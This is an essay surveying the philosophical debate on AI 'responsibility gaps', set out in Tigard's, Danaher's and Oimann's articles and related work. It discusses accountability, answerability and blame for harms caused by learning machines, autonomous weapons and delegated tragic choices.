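# The AI Responsibility Gap Debate: Tigard, Danaher and Oimann

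## The responsibility gap and the kinds of responsibility at stake

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no one is morally responsible for it. The term comes from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Since then, philosophers and lawyers have applied it to self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and, most of all, weapons. They disagree about whether such gaps exist and how bad they would be. Three articles in *Philosophy & Technology* approach the debate very differently. Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates any gap. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome one. Ann-Katrien Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, surveys the dispute over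 lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

### A robot pet and an injured child

Matthias bases one of his examples on AIBO, a robot pet that Sony sold from 1999 and that could learn new words and new ways of walking. He imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its gait in the owner's flat. By trial and error it learns to gallop, which saves battery power by reducing friction with the floor. Then it runs into a small child and injures him.

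Suppose that everyone involved behaved well. The company tested the robot and told buyers that it learns, and the parents followed the instructions. The developers wrote a sound learning procedure, but nobody at the company programmed the robot to gallop or could have known that this one would learn to do so in this flat. The parents only switched on a toy, and they neither chose its gait nor had reason to expect it. The robot caused the injury, but it has no consciousness, and punishing or blaming it would be an empty gesture. Oimann reports that this is the usual reason for not holding machines responsible.

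This is a hard case because a machine causes harm although no human acted with intent or carelessness. Oimann contrasts it with easy cases, such as when an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to target civilians, where the machine is a tool and the engineer is guilty. The line between hard and easy cases is less clear than it seems. A sceptic will ask why the company did not cap the robot's speed indoors. If it should have done so, the company was careless and the case is an easy one.

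### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from a condition on blame, which is that a person is responsible for her actions and their consequences only if she had control over them. She must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to decide freely and choose among alternatives.

Ordinary practice with machines follows this condition. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not expected to explode.

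Learning systems upset this arrangement. Matthias describes the history of programming as a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line can inspect and correct all of them. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts or rules, so people can only feed it test patterns and watch the output. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results. It keeps learning while in use, so the system in operation is no longer quite the one that people tested. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. The maker of a mobile agent may be unable to see it at work, or may hear of a fault only much later.

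In his lift example, the system in an office tower learns the building's traffic to shorten waiting times. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. This can happen without any fault in the system. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its creator has to allow them if it is to improve. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this particular error.

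Having a human check each decision and take responsibility for it is not always practical. Matthias considers a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, built for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers highly improbable by accepting more false alarms, which can cost healthy patients considerable money and cause them considerable distress. A pathologist who verified every result would prevent some of that harm, but places with such a pathologist don't need the machine. In other cases, the machine works too fast for a human to supervise or has better information than the supervisor.

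Society can therefore either do without learning machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible. Matthias thinks the first option is unrealistic because simple programs that people can verify cannot handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis. Blaming someone who is not responsible would be unjust. He concludes that moral practice and legislation must find some way to address the gap. For most of the article, he treats moral and legal responsibility together.

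The strength of the argument depends largely on what a person must control to be responsible. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. In a footnote he considers the reply that makers can at least predict errors statistically, for example by knowing that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He answers that a statistic is no guarantee against error and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This answer is too quick, because a firm that knows three lifts in a hundred will do worse has some foresight of error. Whether that makes the firm responsible for the one stranded executive is a question that recurs throughout the later debate.

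Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, society bears the loss and blames no one. But he worries that learning machines make such cases increasingly common in areas of life where people expect someone to be responsible.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argues that the programmers could not predict or control the aircraft's choice, the commanding officer's orders did not determine it, and the machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Since he holds that a just war requires someone who can justly bear responsibility for each death, he concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

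### What "responsible" can mean

Two conditions for responsibility recur in these arguments. The control condition is that the person had enough control over the outcome. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail does not meet it. The epistemic condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what the outcome might be, so ignorance is an excuse only when it is reasonable. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle does not meet this condition if she had no reason to doubt the label.

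"Responsible" has several senses. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the field, draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three of them. Attributability means that an act expresses the agent's own character or values. For example, a guest who always takes the largest slice shows that he is greedy, even if nobody would demand an explanation. Answerability means that others can ask the agent for reasons, as colleagues may ask a manager why she turned down a proposal. Accountability means that others may fittingly blame or sanction the agent, as they may a driver who hits a cyclist while reading his messages. Legal writers often use "accountability" more loosely, for almost any duty to answer for harm.

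Blame in this sense is closely tied to what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, through which people hold one another responsible. A pedestrian resents a driver who swerves into a puddle to soak her, but she doesn't resent the wind for blowing the same water over her. The parents of the injured child may well feel something like resentment, but there seems to be no proper object for it.

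A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. A surgeon whose patient dies in a faultless operation still owes the family an explanation, though not an apology for wrongdoing. Da Silva warns that finding someone who is answerable does not show that anyone is accountable, or vice versa. Matthias does not separate the two, because he counts a person as responsible if she either should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs or is a proper target of reactive attitudes. His argument from control is much more persuasive about blame than about explanation, since failing to foresee the gallop hardly excuses the robot's makers from explaining what they built.

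Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. The first concerns what has already happened, such as who is to blame for the crash and who should explain it. The second is the duty or readiness to take charge of what is to come, such as an engineer's duty to test the brakes before the car goes on sale. Danaher notes that worries about one tend to lead to worries about the other. People who use machines to shirk their duties beforehand may also escape the duty to repair the damage afterwards.

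Even the definition of a gap is open to dispute. Da Silva defines it as a mismatch in which leading theories of responsibility assign people less responsibility than they should bear according to robust intuitions. On this view, a gap may remain even if a few people are partly to blame. A stricter definition requires that no one be responsible, so a single culprit is enough to close the gap. Neither definition covers every misfortune. When a storm destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions, no one sensibly insists that somebody must be morally responsible. Da Silva finds plausible a test by Johannes Himmelreich that explains why such cases are not gaps. Under this test, there is a gap only if something with at least a minimal kind of agency did the deed, no one is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same would have been responsible. The storm fails the test because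 it has no agency, while whether a galloping toy passes depends on how much agency one attributes to it.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate conflates several problems. They use the term "culpability gap" for the problem Matthias described, in which nobody is a legitimate target of blame. In their example, a driver, a car maker, software firms, a licensing agency and the data of many other drivers all contribute to a crash involving an automated car, and each person may have a good excuse. Large organisations produced such gaps long before machines could learn, so machine learning worsens an old problem. The harm is practical as well as moral, because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

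Their moral accountability gap concerns people's ability to explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her diagnosis. (In Shoemaker's terms this is a gap in answerability; their "culpability" is closer to his accountability.) The public accountability gap is the corresponding failure of officials to explain their decisions to citizens. When software allocates welfare benefits, discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies, and a claimant with a wrong entry in her file may not find out whom to ask. Unlike these backward-looking gaps, the active responsibility gap is forward-looking. It arises when the people who design or use AI do not see their duties or are unable or unwilling to fulfil them. A manager may believe that her product's effects on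 privacy are not her responsibility, and soldiers may know the law but lack the training to resist pressure to misuse a new weapon.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use this scheme to criticise three attitudes. Fatalism, which they find in Matthias and Sparrow, is the view that the gap is new and intractable. The label fits Matthias imperfectly, because he ends by demanding a remedy, though he offers none. Deflationism is the view that the gap is neither new nor a problem. Its most careful defenders, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the risk was as low as technology allowed and nobody bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while for AI this remains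 unsettled, and that leaving the threshold to technical experts would give them a decision that belongs to the public.

The third attitude, solutionism, expects a single tool to close the responsibility gap. Explainable AI may reveal why a system failed only afterwards, too late to help anyone prevent the failure. It is also not always necessary, because a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills, even if its workings are opaque. New liability rules can get victims compensated, but they do not establish who was at fault, and a rich company may absorb the fines.

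Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would instead design the whole system of people, institutions and machines for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved should understand its limits and be morally aware of their own role. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona, where legal proceedings focused on the operator on board. They would also consider the responsibility of the company, which chose to test unsafe features on public roads, and of the state authorities that allowed it. That seems right, but a company that knowingly runs such a risk is careless, or close to it, and the commander also knew what he was deploying. These examples show that people overlook culprits in cases that are easier than they appear, but they don't identify a culprit in the case of the galloping robot.

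Da Silva doubts that the four gaps should be grouped under one name. They have different causes, and solving one can leave another unsolved. For example, a public agency may learn to explain its software's decisions when there is still nobody to blame for a wrong one. The culpability gap is central to the dispute between Tigard, Danaher and Oimann, though Danaher's argument bears especially on forward-looking responsibility.

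### The order of publication

Tigard's article went online on 9 July 2020 and in an issue of the journal in 2021, so later authors cite it under either year. Danaher's followed on 30 March 2022 in the journal's collection on AI and responsibility. In *Introduction to the Topical Collection on AI and Responsibility*, Conradie, Kempt and Königs (2022) present Danaher as contradicting the dominant view that gaps need fixing, and they list Tigard among those who deny that technology creates a distinctive gap. Oimann's article appeared on 5 January 2023.

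The three discuss one another's work only briefly. Danaher gives Tigard a paragraph in his review of earlier work. Oimann summarises Danaher's proposal in a footnote and calls it remarkable. In another footnote, she sets aside the distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability because, she says, writers on autonomous weapons seldom discuss it. She names Tigard as one of the exceptions.

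## Tigard's argument that there is no gap

Matthias argued that society must either give up learning machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Tigard divides the replies into two camps. Pessimists want to scale AI back drastically or stop it altogether. Sparrow, for example, rejects autonomous weapons. Optimists want to keep the machines and bridge the gap. Danaher describes one such proposal by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that a person who supervises and directs a machine is responsible for what it does, as she would be for a human subordinate. Tigard thinks both camps are wrong to assume that the technology opened a gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that people already adjust to very different individuals and can also adjust to machines.

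### The dilemma

Danaher finds a dilemma in Tigard's article. When a machine causes harm, responsibility either traces back to a human or it does not. If it does, people can hold that human responsible, so there is no gap. If it does not, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then there is no fitting target and the demand for a responsible agent is illegitimate. There is no gap in this case either, because nothing is missing that ought to be there.

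The dilemma is sound where harm can be traced to a human, but those are the easy cases. Matthias never denied that a careless engineer is to blame for her carelessness. In the hard cases, Tigard has to infer from the lack of a fitting target for blame that the demand for one was mistaken. This follows if "mistaken" means that blaming any particular person would be unfair, as Matthias himself insists. It does not follow if "mistaken" means that nothing is missing. When a debtor dies penniless, the creditor is still short of her money, even though it would be wrong to collect it from his neighbours.

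Another problem with the inference is that it would make gaps impossible by definition. If the absence of a responsible person showed that nobody had grounds to expect one, anyone could rule out gaps without looking at how learning machines work.

Tigard could reply that people sometimes demand a culprit for no good reason, as when a man whose brother has drowned rages at the sea. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it, which is why nobody speaks of a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets. The dilemma establishes the absence but does not address the need. One sign of a need is that a person used to do the machine's job and others could hold her responsible for how she did it. The grieving man never had anyone to hold responsible for what the sea does, but a patient may have lost such a person if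 a program has replaced her doctor.

The dilemma also fits poorly with Tigard's view, which Danaher notes, that some machines can bear some kinds of responsibility. If Tigard is right, the demand can be directed at a machine even when no human is at fault, so it is not illegitimate. His appeal to flexibility is therefore a separate argument from the dilemma, and probably a better one.

### A blocked email

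*Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou 2025) gives an example that shows how far flexibility can go. A clinic emails a parent that their only child has tested positive for HIV. A neural network that filters spam blocks the message, so the child goes untreated and dies. The case becomes hard if we suppose that the developers tested the filter as thoroughly as anyone knew how, the clinic had good reason to rely on email, and the parent had no reason to look in the spam folder.

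Attributability is of little use here. In a companion article, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) finds it intuitively implausible that a machine's behaviour could express an underlying character. The error doesn't express the developers' character either, since they took every care to avoid it.

Answerability fits this case better, but only in part. On Shoemaker's account, an agent is answerable for an act if she could in principle cite her reasons for doing it instead of something else. The developers can tell the parent why they built the filter and how strict they made it. They can't say why it blocked this message instead of letting it through, because none of them decided that, and the filter had no reasons in the human sense.

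Tigard concedes that it will be difficult to hold anyone or anything accountable for technological harms in a strictly moral sense, since very often no one deserves a response such as punishment. This concession is close to Matthias's original claim.

Suppose instead that a secretary had sorted the post and thrown the letter away. The parent could have asked her why, and could have blamed her if she had been careless. If the letter had looked exactly like an advertisement, blame would have been out of place here too. So the filter deprives the parent of someone who can explain the decision, but of someone to blame only if a human who made the same error would have been careless.

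### Two repairs

Søgaard and Stamatiou quote a sentence in which Tigard offers two ways to repair what he calls a "potential normative mismatch in accountability". The indirect way is to take retrospective measures toward the machine's designers, programmers or users. The direct way is to adopt forward-looking aims in dealing with the machine itself.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024) report in *Find the Gap* that Tigard has a familiar precedent for the indirect repair. Dogs bite unpredictably and are not responsible for it, yet people know how to hold someone accountable when they do. The precedent holds in part. An owner who lets a snappish dog off the lead near children is careless and clearly to blame. An owner who took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay the victim's medical bills, but that does not make her blameworthy. The spam filter's developers are like the careful owner.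 Retrospective measures can make them compensate the parent or explain themselves, but neither supplies the blame that Matthias found missing.

The direct repair is to demand that the machine do better. In another passage quoted by Vallor and Vierkant, Tigard remarks that people punish one another "not necessarily because they deserve to suffer". Often they want the wrongdoer to learn and the future to be better than the past. Developers can pursue the same aim with a filter by marking the blocked message as an error and retraining the network.

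*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* is a follow-up to Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), which discusses in more detail how people might sanction machines. Tigard points out there that societies fine corporations, even though a corporation is unlikely to respond as a remorseful person would. He acknowledges the objection that punishment justified by its effects is a poor picture of moral blame, because it doesn't fully explain people's attitudes and may not separate wrongdoers from everyone else. He also thinks sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. He admits that his mechanisms for holding "diverse objects" responsible depart from the robust responsibility of natural moral agents.

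That admission narrows the disagreement a good deal. If accountability includes any practice that corrects behaviour, machines can be accountable and there is no gap in accountability. But Matthias was asking whether anyone deserves blame for the child's death. Retraining the filter is irrelevant to that question, because it would be just as useful if the filter's mistake had harmed no one.

### Demanding answers from a machine

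Tigard's other companion article starts from Danaher's argument, made in another work, that automation cuts the connection between what people do and what happens around them, and that a flourishing life needs this connection. Tigard calls this the severance problem. He thinks it also arises on a small scale, whenever a device does something puzzling and its user cannot find out why.

His remedy is "technological answerability", a device's capacity to recognise and respond to a human demand for an answer. Suppose an elderly woman's robotic assistant dims the lights and she asks why. It replies that she sleeps better when the evening routine starts at seven. A music app might explain that it recommended a song because she liked similar ones, or because the record label had paid for the placement. These answers are much simpler than a technical explanation of how the network works, which most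 users don't want and couldn't follow.

Many writers propose asking developers to explain what their machines do. Among them, Mark Coeckelbergh argues that only humans can give reasons and that humans should therefore answer for their machines. Tigard replies that people live with the devices and seldom meet the developers. He borrows a model of responsibility as conversation from the philosopher Michael McKenna, in which an agent does something morally significant, the person affected challenges her, and she responds with an excuse, a justification or an admission that she did wrong. If a developer answers in the agent's place, the direct exchange is lost.

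Tigard acknowledges that a machine cannot give reasons as humans do, and he does not claim that engineers should build answerability into every device. A talkative device may deceive its user and leave her understanding less than before. Vallor and Vierkant observe that systems built on language models often make things up when people ask them to explain their own mistakes, so a reply that sounds like a reason may have little to do with what caused the error.

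In the case of the blocked email, an answerable filter could report that the message came from an unknown sender and contained a suspicious link. The parent would learn something true and perhaps useful to others. But she would still lack what McKenna's model describes, because the filter cannot excuse itself or admit a wrong.

### People who cannot explain themselves

Tigard's appeal to flexibility relies on a comparison with people. He points out that "fully functional adult human beings also fail to provide adequate reasons" for their decisions, for example because of implicit bias, and that others still demand answers from them. If people can remain responsible without knowing their own reasons, the opacity of a network should not end responsibility either.

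Vallor and Vierkant agree that failures of knowledge and control are not what distinguishes AI. They cite experiments in which cues that people did not consciously notice influenced their choices. In one, national flags led participants to vote for more central parties. They add that researchers hotly dispute whether such findings replicate and how much they matter outside the laboratory. However, Vallor and Vierkant object that Tigard never justifies the practices he relies on. Philosophers who share the view of human agency he cites think it is a problem that people demand reasons nobody can give, and some doubt that humans are responsible agents at all. The comparison between humans and machines could therefore count against holding humans responsible as easily as it supports holding machines responsible.

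Their own justification comes from the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer. On this view, responsible agency is a skill, more like mountain biking than lactose intolerance, and people acquire and maintain it through the reactions of others. Resenting a thoughtless friend is justified because it helps make him more thoughtful, even if he had less control over his behaviour last time than anyone supposed.

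This works only if the friend minds. He has to be open to shame, remorse and the risk of losing people's trust, and a machine is open to none of these. Vallor and Vierkant call this difference a vulnerability gap and think it shows that Tigard is too optimistic. Tigard comes close to seeing the problem himself in the article on answerability, where he writes that responses to others make sense only if the target can hear, understand and respond appropriately, and that people adjust their responses when dealing with children or psychopaths. But retraining a spam filter does not bring it closer to full participation in the practice, as growing up can for a child.

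The people behind a machine could feel what it cannot, but Vallor and Vierkant argue that modern organisations shield them from feeling it. They compare two misdiagnoses that leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician who knows the patient misreads the results and cannot say why, even in hindsight. She and the patient still know that she has to answer for the error, and the patient's pain may make her more careful next time. In the second, the patient uploads test results to an autonomous system. A medical professional, who works in a team with engineers and data scientists, checks the system only by periodic sampling. Nobody on the team has met the patient or clearly owes the patient an answer. But if the medical professional had invented, built and deployed the system alone, she would plainly have to answer for its error, even though she would understand the error no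 better.

That last variation makes a convincing case that the division of labour blocks answerability. A hospital could at least partly remedy this by appointing a doctor to each patient who must answer for the system's results and has the power to act on complaints. Without that power, the doctor would be like the airline desk agent in another of their examples, who faces a stranded passenger's anger and can do nothing about the flight. We learn less from the variation about blame. Vallor and Vierkant themselves say that blame depends on further facts, and if the lone inventor took every reasonable precaution, she owes the patient an answer but does not deserve resentment. Their vulnerability gap is therefore different from Matthias's gap, and closing it would not close his.

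### Can anyone tell what was foreseeable?

Søgaard and Stamatiou reach Tigard's conclusion by a different argument. They begin with how developers train a neural network. Developers give the network random weights, feed it random batches of data, and adjust the weights after each batch to reduce the error. This procedure does not find the best set of weights, and for some networks the number of sets that are better only than nearby ones grows exponentially with the number of weights. Once the network is in use, the data it receives also keep changing.

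They infer from these facts that nobody can separate a network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones. Since they tie responsibility for harm to foreseeability, they find no principled alternative to holding a developer responsible for all of the network's errors or for none.

Søgaard and Stamatiou hold that networks create a gap only if responsibility for their harms is harder to assign than responsibility for harms that humans cause. They argue that humans are in the same position as networks. Chance shapes our genes, our experiences arrive in no predictable order, and nothing suggests that we end up in an optimal state. If anything, we are more opaque than a network, whose numbers a developer can at least print out. They conclude that we face the choice between all and nothing everywhere, so technology has added no gap.

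They support this with two older cases. In philosopher Alfred Mele's thought experiment, Diana knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe. She assembles a zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will bring about a certain event thirty years later. Søgaard and Stamatiou focus on the intuition that Diana is to blame. They then replace Diana with an ordinary programmer and Ernie with a network with 80 billion weights. The programmer can't calculate what her creation will do, so the argument for blaming her fails and the question of her responsibility is open again.

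The other case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, decided in New York in 1928. A railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell over and injured a woman a considerable distance away. The majority found no liability, and Søgaard and Stamatiou take from it the rule that a careless person is liable only for the types of harm that her carelessness could be expected to cause. The minority held that a negligent wrongdoer is liable for all the consequences. Søgaard and Stamatiou think that the majority's rule is unworkable for networks, and that under the minority's rule anyone could be ruined by bad luck. They see more promise in managing risk by restraining whatever is most effective to restrain. A regulator would take a harmful spam filter off the market, and would restrain its developer only if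 she seemed likely to release more of them.

The argument's mistake is to treat a network's outputs as unforeseeable because its training is unpredictable. Random starting weights make it hard to predict which network the training will produce, but developers can test the finished network before they release it. If a spam filter blocks two legitimate messages in every thousand, they can foresee that it will sooner or later block an important one, though not which one. Under the majority's rule in *Palsgraf*, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, and lost mail is the obvious type to expect from a spam filter. Whether a child's death belongs to that type is debatable, but courts have to settle such questions in cases without computers too. Søgaard and Stamatiou also say that the risk estimates for machines can be tested and improved, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all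 outputs are equally unforeseeable.

The comparison with humans has a similar weakness. The guard could not have known about the fireworks, but he could have known that a dropped package may break, and he didn't need to understand his own brain to know the difference. If the comparison did hold, it would be awkward support for Tigard, who believes that ordinary practices of responsibility work well enough to cover machines, because Søgaard and Stamatiou would have shown that those practices are in equal trouble for humans and machines.

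### Two rivals

Elena Popa argues that a machine cannot be responsible because its goals depend on humans. Her view rules out Tigard's direct repair if that is meant to make the machine itself responsible, though developers could still retrain it. It does not show that the indirect repair succeeds. Matthias's robot pet galloped to save battery power. Its makers might well have given it that goal, but nobody chose galloping as the means, so tracing the goal back to them is not enough to make them responsible for the injured child.

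Kiener finds too much responsibility among the humans involved. He understands responsibility as answerability. On his account, it is enough for a person to be answerable for a harm that she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents a second time. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

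Many people involved in an AI system meet this condition. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up a self-driving car. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused this. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, as are any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. Kiener concludes that AI brings an abundance of responsibility. However, calling all these people to answer is impracticable, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

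Kiener's condition is controversial. Shoemaker says explicitly that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. Even if Kiener is right, the parents of the dead child in the email case would hear from many people who had each taken care, and would have no one to blame. Kiener replies that once a fair scheme of answering is in place, it is unclear what need for blame remains, except where the inquiry uncovers a fault. This reply gives Tigard's dilemma the premise it lacked, a reason to think that nothing is missing when there is no one to blame. The reason is plausible, but it depends on a scheme that does not yet exist, and Kiener's own dilemma shows how hard it would be to set up.

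Kiener suggests starting with someone who volunteers to take responsibility. A developer who declares that she takes responsibility permits the victims to hold her answerable, so they don't have to pick her out arbitrarily. Tigard similarly thinks that doctors should often take the blame for medical errors, even when the harm was unavoidable.

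## Danaher's argument that some gaps should be welcomed

A doctor who takes the blame for an unavoidable error gives the victims someone to turn to, but she feels guilty and her reputation may suffer. Danaher thinks that for some decisions, nobody should have to bear this burden. Unlike Tigard, he accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps, and in 2016 he warned that these gaps might frustrate the public's wish for retribution. His case for welcoming some of them rests on three claims. First, moral choices are often tragic because they involve conflicts that no decision can fully resolve. Second, people cope with such choices in three ways, each of which has drawbacks. Third, machines reduce the drawbacks of one of these ways, delegation, but only if people accept a responsibility gap.

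### Tragic choices

Suppose a hospital board can fund either more dialysis places, which would keep a dozen patients with kidney failure alive, or several hundred hip replacements, which would let people walk without pain, but not both. Either way, some patients will go without treatment that the hospital would ordinarily owe them. For Danaher, this makes the choice tragic, and any decision the board makes will carry a moral "taint".

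Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. One argument is that "ought implies can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The board cannot fund both projects, so it has no duty to fund both, and it wrongs nobody by funding one. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, argue instead that examining the outcomes more closely settles the conflict. The board could count quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health, and fund whichever project yields more. If that is the hip project, the board has no remaining duty to pay for dialysis.

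Danaher replies with the philosopher Bernard Williams's contrast between conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Suppose a man believes that he married on a Friday and also that he married on 18 November 2017, which was a Saturday. Once he checks the calendar, the belief about Friday disappears. But if he wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York, and he goes to Aruba, he may still regret missing New York. Williams held that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. A board member who accepts the calculation may still feel that she has failed the kidney patients, and this lingering obligation is called a moral remainder.

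The feeling alone proves little, since people also feel guilty about accidents that were not their fault. Danaher therefore adds two grounds from the philosopher Lisa Tessman. The first is that values are plural, so a gain in mobility does not cancel a loss of life. The second is that persons are unique and equally valuable, so helping a hip patient does not discharge a duty to a kidney patient. These grounds are a good answer to the consequentialist but a weaker one to "ought implies can", because someone can accept both grounds and still hold that a duty no longer applies once it is impossible to fulfil.

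Danaher leaves the dispute open. He thinks it is enough if values seem plural to people or if people are uncertain. A board member who ranks life above mobility will go on wondering whether she ranked them correctly, and only "strong moral ideologues" avoid such doubts. This fallback makes his first claim much easier to accept, but it supports only the conclusion that choices feel tragic, not that the hospital still owes anyone anything.

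### Three ways of coping

Illusionism means convincing oneself that the choice was not tragic, as the board might do by telling itself that the figures settled the matter. Danaher regards the philosophical arguments against dilemmas as a sophisticated form of illusionism. A cruder form is professing concern for the climate while taking international flights. He thinks illusionism is morally the least attractive strategy, but it prevents the endless brooding that would stop a board from deciding anything.

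Delegation means getting someone or something else to decide. Danaher borrows an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a common field fairly may take the dispute to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator merely told them to divide it fairly, he would hand the burden of deciding back to them.

In responsibilisation, the board makes the choice itself, admits what it is sacrificing and accepts responsibility. Most writers on responsibility gaps assume this is best. Danaher warns it encourages people to blame others too quickly. He cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the user of an automated car takes the blame for a crash even though she had no say in the car's design.

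| Strategy | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Illusionism | Less stress; avoids paralysis | Rewards ignorance; collapses if the truth comes out |
| Delegation | Moves the burden to someone better able to bear it | May overload that person; weakens the delegator's moral agency |
| Responsibilisation | Develops moral agency; faces the truth | Guilt, scapegoating and excessive punishment |

### Why a machine would cost less

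If the board hands its decision to a committee of doctors, the distress passes to the doctors. A machine could weigh the costs, waiting lists and likely outcomes without feeling any. But if board members must still answer for the result as though they had chosen it themselves, they have the same reason to feel guilty as before. Danaher concludes that people have to accept a gap, in which the machine cannot be responsible and nobody traces responsibility to the board. The gap is mainly forward-looking. Board members tell themselves and others that the choice is not theirs to make, which makes it illegitimate to blame them afterwards.

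His example of overloaded delegates is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof extends the point to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage, though she expects to keep arguing for closing gaps. These are good examples of work to hand to a machine, but they don't show that anyone should welcome a gap. The harm to moderators comes largely from what they have to see. Software could review that material instead, while Facebook remained fully responsible for what it published.

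Danaher limits his proposal to tragic choices where people are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs. He also assumes that machines cannot suffer over their decisions. People who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral decisions, so he thinks they must keep enough hard choices for themselves. He leaves it to each society to work out how many are enough.

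### Four objections

One objection is that a lottery would do as well. Three sailors on a sinking raft that can carry only two may draw lots, and the board could do the same. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes right and notes that machines can help run large ones. But he replies that in many allocations some claims are stronger than others, and people want a decision that reflects the differences. This is a fair reply, though a machine that weighs claims, unlike a lottery, needs a source for its weights.

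The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate lose none of their responsibility. In his view, a board that would have been responsible for dividing the money itself is just as responsible if it uses a machine. Danaher gives three replies. First, the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that follows, so one may be blameless when the other is not. Second, awareness of the tragedy should make people slower to blame those who delegate. Third, he thinks nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice, even without delegation. He supports the first reply with Raz's arbitrator, but the comparison is weak. The farmers can leave the decision to the arbitrator partly because he is responsible for it and they can blame him if he takes a bribe, whereas nobody takes his place when the delegate is a machine.

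Firms might also exploit the argument. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's own responsibility by using a technology in a way that keeps others from demanding an account. In their example, Facebook's algorithms facilitated antisemitic advertising. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility, citing the complexity of the system, even though it controlled the algorithms and profited from the advertisements. Danaher replies that if a choice is truly tragic, delegating it launders nothing of value. To stop firms from merely pretending that a choice is tragic, he wants open deliberation beforehand about whether it is and whether delegation is worth the loss of agency. Social insurance funds could compensate the victims of unexpected harm. His reply deals with the Facebook case, since there was no serious moral claim in favour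 of the advertisements. It is less reassuring about a board that cuts dialysis to pay for a new lobby and describes the cut as a painful necessity. Someone independent would have to check that claim, and would need to see how the money was divided and why.

The last objection is that algorithms expose trade-offs that people could otherwise ignore. Danaher uses the example of COMPAS, which American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that a system cannot satisfy every plausible standard of fairness at once.

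An example with invented numbers shows the problem. In one group of 100 defendants, 50 will reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 will. Suppose an algorithm flags 80% of future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who will not. Defendants who will not reoffend therefore have a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged in the first group and a 5% chance in the second, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

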